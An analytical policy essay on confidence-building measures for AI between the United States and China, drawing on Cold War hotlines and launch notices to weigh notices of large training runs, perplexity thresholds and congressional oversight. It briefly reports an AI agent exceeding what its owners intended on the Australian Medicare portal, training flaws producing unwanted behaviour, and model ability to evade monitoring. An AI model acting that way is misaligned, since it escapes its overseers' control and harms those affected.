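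A war can start by mistake. A general who sees 50,000 foreign troops moving towards the border cannot easily tell an exercise from an invasion, and mobilising just in case may alarm the other side. Advance notice helps, partly because its absence is also informative. In an invented example, one large troop movement in 100 is the start of an attack, states announce 95 per cent of their genuine exercises, and an attacker sends a false announcement half the time. An announced movement then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being an attack, and an unannounced one about 9 per cent. Notices can therefore be useful even when some are lies, though the general would learn almost nothing from an announcement if attackers always lied.

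Arms control restricts the weapons themselves. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side, whereas the 1988 launch agreement let both sides test as many missiles as they liked if they gave a day's notice. Verification means checking that a state has kept its promise, for instance with satellites or inspectors. Arms control usually needs a lot of it, because hiding 100 missiles would give a state an advantage. A launch notice needs much less, because the other side's radar will show whether the missile flew when and where the notice said.

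*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that confidence-building measures are often voluntary and that states can revise or drop them more easily than treaties. This makes them relatively easy to agree on, but a government can also stop complying with few consequences when relations get worse, which is when it most needs to reassure the other side.

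### The Cold War record

| Agreement | What the parties promised |
|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Immediate notice of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or of unidentified objects on warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war; advance notice of missile launches beyond national territory towards the other side |
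| Incidents at Sea agreement, May 1972 | No mock attacks on each other's ships, no interference with their formations, agreed signals, and a yearly review |
| Helsinki Final Act, August 1975 | At least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres in Europe by more than 25,000 troops, with their purpose, size, area and dates |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | An office in each capital to send and receive notices at any hour |
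| Launch notices, May 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the date, launch area and impact area |

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The hotline between Washington and Moscow that opened in August 1963 was a teletype, because text is harder to misunderstand than a voice and leaves time for translation. The two governments exchanged about 20 messages over it during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading to the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria.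 The hotline let both leaders explain themselves quickly, but it did not improve relations between them.

The 1971 agreement is much harder to judge, because its successes would be panics that never happened. It was tested in November 1979, when training data got into the American warning system by mistake and showed a large Soviet attack. Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger days later, apparently after reading press reports. The United States does not seem to have notified him, although the agreement arguably did not cover a false alarm that no real object had caused.

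The best evidence for confidence-building measures comes from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. By one widely used count, serious incidents between their forces fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. The Soviet navy grew over that period, so the fall probably wasn't due to fewer encounters. Both navies had other reasons to be careful, and the count depends on what officers chose to report, but they valued the agreement enough to keep up their reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement applied only to the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

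The Helsinki notices, part of the same Final Act that the Helsinki Commission monitors, were political promises with no legal force. In September 1981 the Soviet Union held Zapad-81, an exercise with about 100,000 troops, while the Solidarity movement was meeting in neighbouring Poland. Moscow announced the exercise but left out the number of troops. In 1986 the European states, the United States and Canada agreed on stricter terms in Stockholm. They lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops and doubled the notice period to 42 days. They also added verification, which the Helsinki terms had lacked, by giving each other a right to inspect suspicious exercises.

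Russia and the West have largely stopped using the Vienna Document, the successor to those rules. Russia often avoided its requirements by holding exercises at short notice or describing one large exercise as several small ones. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops on its border. Russia gave none and invaded later that month.

The risk reduction centres and the launch notices have lasted better. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to extend the centres' work to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Two governments that wanted to exchange notices about AI could start with an existing office.

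A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for sharing warning data, which might have helped in such a case. It never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability.

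### Versions for AI

The first detailed proposals for confidence-building measures on AI were about weapons. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worry about drones and robotic ships in disputed areas. A human officer can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous system might keep following its programming when doing so no longer makes sense. They wrote that no AI system could understand broad guidance. The best models now can, but AI agents still go beyond what their owners intended, as OpenAI's did with the Australian Medicare portal.

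One proposal is an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a counterpart to the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement for systems that act without an operator. It would set rules for how these systems behave near another state's forces and help both sides work out whether a person intended a provocation. The idea is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) to study it and a workshop that followed. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

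An incidents agreement would also need to define the systems it covers. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, suggest covering a system if it depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets and also helps to choose targets or apply force, even with a person supervising. This would cover most of the systems now in use, which definitions requiring "full autonomy" leave out. They also argue that uncertainty about these weapons pushes rivals to spend more, since each government would rather overestimate the other's weapons than fall behind.

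Shoker and colleagues deal with general-purpose models instead. Their report came out of a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and its co-authors include staff of Anthropic and Microsoft. They argue that safety research is separate from capability research, so rivals can share their safety work without giving away their capability work. The workshop set few deadlines, so most of the timings below are illustrative.

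| Measure | What a government sends | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whether an AI system or a person took an action, and whether the government intended it | The other side's leaders or duty officers | At once, during a crisis |
| Incident sharing | What a system did, the harm and the remedy, without its code | The affected state, and a shared database | Within about three days for serious incidents |
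| Advance notice | The date, rough location and scale of a large training run or weapons test | A counterpart office | About a month before |
| Joint tests and exercises | Staff, scenarios and problems to solve together | The participating states, perhaps through a neutral host | Once or twice a year |
| Exchange of evaluation methods | Test questions, scoring rules and examples of requests a model should refuse | Government testing institutes and developers | Before testing, and after each revision |

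States using an AI hotline would have to establish who or what had made a decision. Shoker and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he said nothing because he trusted the cruiser's more advanced system over his own judgment. If officers on the spot defer to a machine like this, a foreign government has little chance of knowing whether an action was ordered or was a mistake.

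A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. During the Chinese balloon crisis of February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage that would encourage bolder American behaviour. Another suggested that Chinese officers were afraid of being blamed for a mistake. Either explanation would apply equally to a call about AI, so another hotline would probably not solve the problem.

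Incident sharing needs a definition of "incident," which the workshop did not agree on. It also needs somebody to receive the reports, check them and protect trade secrets. Participants compared this job to the work of the national emergency teams that already exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Australian government could have used such a system after the Medicare breach.

States can base joint exercises on a fictional crisis, so that nobody has to bring a secret AI model. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs an annual exercise, Locked Shields, which attracted more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Shoker and colleagues suggest adding AI models to it, and they name UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, as another possible host. UNIDIR has a project on confidence-building measures for AI, and its *AI and International Security* describes the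 first phase, which mapped the risks. Rival states could begin with exercises among retired officials and academics, who can speak more freely than diplomats.

States can exchange evaluation methods without revealing much about their best models, but some test questions are themselves dangerous. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons has to include hard questions about those weapons. American export rules restrict sharing some of this information with foreigners, and many developers test only with material those rules don't cover.

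The nuclear record suggests that states should start with simple exchanges. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive details. The United States and China could therefore exchange a list of test questions long before they let each other's engineers examine an AI model.

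### Notice of a very large training run

The proposal most like missile launch notification is for states to warn each other before training a very large model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a domestic version, in which companies notify their own government before training one. In 2024 the usual threshold was 10^26 operations, the individual calculations performed during training. Belfield expected the threshold to rise so that it would keep covering only a few systems. An agreement between the United States and China might now use 10^27, about 50 times the estimate he gives for GPT-4.

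The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity used, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 200,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity, together perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^27 operations after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

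Thirty days before the start, the American government would send a notice to a duty office in Beijing, and China would do the same for its own developers. The notice might contain the following:

| Subject | In the notice | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Planned operations, rounded to 1, 3 or 10 × 10^27 | The exact number and type of chips |
| Time | Start date and expected length | The developer's plans for later models |
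| Place | The country and region | The layout and security of the site |
| Purpose | The developer, and whether the military is paying for the model | Training data and methods |
| Safety | Which tests will follow, and who will run them | Weaknesses that the tests find |

A second message at the end of the run would confirm whether it had finished or stopped early and give its approximate final size. If the developer planned to use the model internally before any release, the message should mention that too. Otherwise the other government might wrongly assume that an unreleased model was not in use.

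The receiving state could check part of the notice using satellite photographs. With cooling and other equipment, 200,000 chips of that kind would need roughly 280 megawatts, and a site of that size has large, visible substations and cooling plant. If the notice named a region with no such site, it would be wrong or incomplete. But analysts could not tell from photographs whether the chips were training one large model or answering customers' questions. They could only estimate the largest training run the site could support, and newer chips might multiply that figure several times.

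Closer checks would need cooperation. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. Belfield proposes this for domestic regulation. Letting a rival's auditor do it would be a much bigger concession, and would be close to arms control inspection rather than a confidence-building measure.

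Advance notice would be most useful if one side was considering sabotage. Hatz describes the theory of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," under which rival powers would threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter attempts at dominance through superintelligence. A government that accepted this theory might attack a data centre because it mistook a commercial project for a secret military one. Advance notice could prevent that. However, a saboteur would also learn from the notice when the site was busiest, which is a good reason to leave out the site's layout and security.

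### Where to set the threshold

Computing power is a crude guide to what a model will be able to do, because better methods let developers get more from the same chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave figures on how well the company's successive models predict text and argued that developers should compare their models on this basis instead.

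Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

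OpenAI's leaders want to use such measurements to set limits on AI. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Between states, such a limit would be arms control. Two governments could instead use the same measurements just to decide when to notify each other, but they would face most of the same problems.

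One problem is that pretraining loss is now falling faster, so developers would cross any threshold based on it sooner. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR of OpenAI's figures for 13 models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A threshold set 0.044 below the best model's loss would have lasted two years at the old rate. At the new rate, a developer would cross it in about three and a half months, which may be too little time for diplomats to arrange a meeting.

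Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback on its results.

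His figures make this criticism convincing. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability measure and its o1 scored 142.5, although their losses were almost the same, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A threshold based on loss could therefore have required a notice for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

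Kaplan also thinks developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Thomas Larsen and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). They imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones might fool an outsider. Larsen and his colleagues want technical auditors to have access to a developer's training methods and data, but a rival government would be the last to get that access.

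Even honest developers would struggle to compare their scores. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects the scores. Measuring the loss per character would remove part of that difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts. That seems right for a few American companies. Between the United States and China, someone would also have to keep the texts out of both sides' training data and watch the tests being run.

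Kaplan's remaining objection is that if only pretraining counts, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody wanted. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training environments contributed to recent incidents. A notice would create a weaker incentive than a limit, but a company that wanted to avoid attention could still shift its effort to reinforcement learning.

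He would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are probably better indicators of danger, but a developer can measure them only after training. An advance notice would need a figure that the developer knows beforehand, and the planned number of operations is the simplest. Governments could leave the capability results for the second message. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit despite its faults, because developers could amend it over time. Governments could likewise review a notification threshold every six months and amend it.

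### Lies, rivals and missing traces

Governments can lie in such notices. China or the United States could announce a commercial model and train a military one at the same site. As the troop example showed, a notice loses its value only if dishonest governments send one as reliably as honest ones do. A defector, a leaked document or a satellite photograph can also expose some lies and discredit every later notice. That risk deters a government that expects to need the other side's trust again, but it would not have deterred Russia in February 2022.

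Disclosure can also help a rival. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Beijing might respond to notice of a record-breaking run by funding a bigger one, and rounding the figures would not prevent that. The risk is smaller if the other side's intelligence services already know roughly what is coming, which is likely for a site that draws as much power as a city. It is larger for safety tests, because a detailed account of what a model refuses to do also shows what it could do. Shoker and colleagues add that weaker states may expect to lose from any exchange. The United States and China both have plenty of data already, so an offer of shared data might not attract either.

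Private companies hold most of the facts about American AI, so Washington could not reliably notify other states unless US law required developers to report to it first. Shoker and colleagues warn that officials may struggle to reassure another country if they don't know what companies at home can do. Companies can sometimes share information themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other, though no treaty or law required it, but both are American companies that chose what to publish.

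AI also leaves less evidence than missiles do. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argues that lying is easier when a technology gives little sign of planned wrongdoing. Belfield responds that the largest training runs are unusually visible because they need enormous data centres. Many steps in the chip supply chain also have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

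His answer works well for pretraining but less well for what comes after it. A developer can spread reinforcement learning over many smaller jobs, and a thief can copy a finished model without training anything. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the development other governments would most want to hear about might never involve a run large enough to require a notice. Counting all the computing power a developer spends on a model over its lifetime would close part of this gap, but other governments would then have to rely almost entirely on the developer's own records.

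## Who would deal with foreign governments

Someone in the US government would have to notify China of a large training run, but the 2026 proposals say very little about who. Baird goes furthest. She raises a question about alliances and calls for agreements with China, but she does not name a negotiator. Sunstein's regulator might have to consult the secretary of state. Sanders has talked about a treaty, but the department he wants would mainly police companies. Hassabis's standards body would test foreign models too, so it would soon deal with foreign companies and probably their governments. The committees that Slotkin, Van Hollen, Luján, Hickenlooper and Gallego want have no announced role in foreign talks.

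### Who may speak for the United States

Under the Constitution the president conducts negotiations with foreign governments, in person or through anyone he picks. The Supreme Court declared in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) that Congress cannot intrude on them. Historians have attacked the Court's reasoning, but no later decision has given legislators a right to take part.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the president can still decline to ratify it. Presidents often avoid the vote by making other kinds of agreement, which now far outnumber treaties. All the Cold War hotline and notification agreements took effect without a treaty vote, so Trump could promise to notify China of training runs on his own authority.

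The president would probably need Congress's approval to accept a cap on military AI. Under a 1961 law, the president cannot commit the country to reduce or limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or under a law passed by Congress. President Nixon submitted the SALT I missile freeze to both chambers in 1972 for this reason. Nobody has settled whether an AI model counts as an armament under the 1961 law.

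Congress also has a right to find out what the president has agreed to. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 gave the State Department 60 days to send Congress the text of any agreement that was not a treaty. Since 2023 the department has had to report every month, and to include non-binding arrangements that could significantly affect foreign policy. But the reports go to party leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, so a joint committee on AI would have no right to them unless Congress amended the act. They also arrive after the agreements have been made. The rule for non-binding arrangements exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and these may include the most important arrangements on AI.

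An executive council could negotiate with foreign governments if the president let it, but it would have to consult the secretary of state before concluding an agreement. A council in Congress could send members abroad, question foreign officials, hold hearings and refuse to fund an agreement, but it could not promise a foreign government anything. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. Nobody has ever been convicted under it, and the State Department said in 1975 that the act did not appear to restrict members of Congress doing their legislative work.

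Legislators can still seriously damage a negotiation. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders warning that the next president could revoke a nuclear agreement that Congress had not approved. President Obama made the agreement anyway, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. A later president could likewise withdraw from an AI agreement that rests only on one president's word.

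### How legislators joined in nuclear diplomacy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the United States share nuclear materials and know-how with other countries, but each agreement first had to sit before the JCAE for 30 days while Congress was in session. *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, an archive of its hearings at Stanford University, traces many of these agreements to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. By 1960 the United States had agreements with about 40 countries. The committee had no formal veto over the civilian ones, but the officials who negotiated them needed its goodwill for their next bill. For military agreements, Congress in 1958 required a 60-day wait, during which the two chambers could block the agreement by concurrent resolution.

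The review affected what allies received. The 1958 law restricted information on weapon design to countries that had already made "substantial progress" in building such weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Opposition on the committee also helped keep submarine reactor technology from France, which got only enriched uranium for a land-based prototype.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did its most valuable work by checking how an arrangement operated in practice. In late 1960, some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe, where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. At one base, the members found a single American sentry with a rifle guarding the weapons. They urged the government to improve its control, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. The committee could inspect the arrangement because it had the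 clearances, brought a Los Alamos physicist, and did not depend on the Pentagon's account.

The JCAE wanted to encourage civilian exports and was less alert to their dangers. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The following month Nixon offered power reactors to Egypt and Israel. Congress responded that October by giving both chambers 60 days to block any agreement that covered large reactors, so the committee no longer had the main say.

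Since *Chadha*, Congress can stop a civilian nuclear agreement only by passing a law, which the president may veto. It has never done so, but it has attached conditions. In 1985 it let an agreement with China take effect but banned exports under it until the president certified, among other things, that China had given assurances about not helping other countries build nuclear weapons. No president did so until 1998. Congress could require a similar waiting period before model weights or dangerous test questions are transferred to a foreign government. Incident alerts would have to be exempt because they can't be delayed for 30 days.

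In 1985 the Senate tried a different method, the Arms Control Observer Group. Presidents had signed three nuclear treaties with Moscow since 1974, and the Senate had approved none of them. As new talks opened in Geneva, the leaders of both parties chose senators, including Richard Lugar, Sam Nunn and Ted Stevens, to observe them. The senators received classified briefings from the American negotiators and met Soviet officials informally, but did not negotiate.

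The Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, and the START treaty on long-range weapons by 93 to 6 in 1992. The observers probably helped, because by then both parties had senators who understood the texts and had raised their objections early. Senate leaders still postponed the 1988 debate until Moscow had clarified the inspection rules. Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hard-liner also made it easier for conservatives to vote for his treaty. President Carter had let members of Congress attend the SALT II talks as advisers, but that treaty never reached a vote.

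The group was much less active by the late 1990s. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, with only 48 votes in favour. Partisan hostility was much of the reason, but another was that few Republicans had followed the negotiations closely enough to defend the treaty.

### The Wolf Amendment

A council that wanted to talk to China would have to be careful about where in the government it was housed. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, put a clause into a spending law that barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using federal money to cooperate bilaterally with China. Congress has kept renewing a version of it.

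That May, within weeks of the ban, the science office's director, John Holdren, took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington, and the office spent about $3,500 on them. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use a spending law to stop the president's chosen representative from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office disagreed and found that the science office had broken the law. No court has ruled on the dispute. But Wolf chaired the subcommittee that funded the science office, and Congress cut the office's budget by roughly a third for the following year.

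Later versions let the office go ahead if it certifies to the appropriations committees, 30 days in advance and after consulting the FBI, that the contact carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China. It must also certify that the contact will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The ban does not cover meetings among many countries.

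A council housed in the science office could attend a UN meeting with Chinese scientists but would have to give a month's notice before exchanging test methods with the same people in Beijing. One certification might cover a series of routine meetings, but it would be a poor basis for an incident channel, because officials cannot certify in advance what an emergency will require them to disclose.

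The ban does not cover the Treasury or the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, so CAISI can talk to Chinese counterparts if its superiors agree. The administration's plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House could bring them under the ban, depending on which office employs them. Congress would do better to settle the matter in the law that creates the council, either by exempting the council or by placing it outside the offices the ban covers.

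### The channels open in late 2026

| Channel | Who speaks for the United States | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | CAISI | None |
| Official US-China dialogue and incident channel | So far, mainly the Treasury secretary | Equal partner |
| Unofficial dialogues | Nobody; scholars and former officials speak for themselves | Chinese experts take part |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody; members serve as individuals | Chinese scientists are members |
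| UN Security Council | The US ambassador, on the president's instructions | Permanent member with a veto |
| Manchester Compact | The president and his G20 negotiators | G20 member |

CAISI's foreign work is mostly with allies. In 2024 its predecessor and Britain's AI safety institute jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. That year the predecessor also helped found an international network of such institutes, whose members include Britain, Japan, Canada and the European Union. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and Britain took over as coordinator. These contacts are useful for agreeing on how to test models, but CAISI has no permanent leader and is now a weak partner.

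The British institute communicates more directly with its head of government. On 29 November it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

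Official talks with China on AI have restarted under Trump. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed on new safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would produce.

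Economic officials have run the talks since. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. This arrangement regularly brings AI issues to senior officials. It also puts safety warnings in the same negotiation as tariffs, where either government could suspend the warnings to gain leverage.

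Days later Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government's English text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless, but it is not encouraging that the two governments published different names for the technology their incident channel covers.

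More serious gaps remain. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Bessent had said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAISI would be the obvious body to handle that exchange.

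Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one. Congress would need the text of the agreement to know which promise Trump made. If the Pentagon carries out the agreement, the exemption in the reporting law might let the administration withhold the text. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

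Unofficial dialogues are less exposed to changes of government. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese specialists on military AI since 2019, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have gathered leading scientists from both countries since 2023. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that experts met at Brookings in October 2026 to discuss practical steps for the official talks. Participants can test ideas that neither government is ready to propose, but they cannot commit anyone to them. The Chinese participants may also have less freedom than the Americans to depart from official policy.

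The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had earlier proposed giving governments more influence, through a council of 40 countries that could amend the experts' annual report by a two-thirds vote. The paper argued that governments would take a report more seriously if they had helped to approve it, and that leaving out the leading AI countries would badly damage the panel's credibility. The UN instead chose a single panel of individuals, which protects the scientists' independence but makes their findings easier for Washington to ignore. A standing US council on AI could at least send the panel evidence and publish a reply to its reports.

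AI company leaders appealed to the Security Council for global safeguards in September 2026, the same day Sanders announced his bill (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Security Council has far more power than a scientific panel. In 2004, for example, it ordered every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But any permanent member, including the United States, can veto a resolution. The executives can influence Trump, but they have no vote on the Security Council. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

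Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 includes China, unlike the network of AI institutes, but its declarations are not binding and normally need consensus. The other members could go ahead without Trump, as they did when they adopted a declaration at the 2025 Johannesburg summit, which the United States boycotted. But a compact on frontier AI would be much less useful without the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

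### An office, a seat or a group of observers

Congress could connect a standing AI council to this diplomacy in at least three ways.

| Arrangement | Authority | Secrecy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison office inside the council | In an executive council, technical exchanges and any talks the president assigns; in a congressional one, fact-finding only | Can protect foreign test results if it has secure systems and cleared staff | Good if a law creates the office; poor if an order does |
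| Seat for the State Department | Can negotiate on the president's instructions | Long experience with confidential talks, but may not share them with the council | The department lasts, while its priorities change with each president |
| Observer status for legislators | None to negotiate, though senators vote on any treaty | Members can see classified material, but the Constitution protects them if they reveal it in debate | Members often serve under several presidents |

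The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that a liaison office can work. It exchanges safety information with regulators in more than 40 countries and signed its first nuclear safety protocol with China in 1981. Reactor inspectors share an interest in avoiding accidents, regardless of relations between their governments. An AI liaison office could exchange test methods and receive incident alerts at any hour. If the council belonged to Congress, the office receiving alerts would have to be part of an executive agency and be legally required to send the council copies of its messages.

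A seat for the State Department would make it less likely that the council and the diplomats contradicted each other. But it might be the wrong department, since Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the talks with China. The law could instead give the seat to whoever the president has put in charge of AI negotiations. The State Department is also less permanent than it looks, having dismissed more than 1,300 employees in July 2025. On a congressional council, its official would probably sit as an observer, like the executive members of the Helsinki Commission, and might tell the council little.

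Legislators who observe talks can remember what an earlier administration promised, which would have been useful when the Geneva talks lapsed. If the aim is a treaty, these observers should mostly be senators, because representatives don't vote on treaties. If an agreement needs legislation or funding, a joint committee would have an advantage over a Senate group, because both chambers must approve those.

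The liaison office seems the best place to start, because most of what the two governments have agreed so far is technical or urgent, and none of it needs a vote. Congressional observers would matter much more if the talks turned to limits on AI, but a president can exclude them. Reagan had a reason to admit senators because he needed 67 votes for a treaty. Trump does not need the Senate's consent to run an incident channel, so Congress would have to offer him something else, such as money for the channel or a law requiring developers to supply the information he has promised to share.
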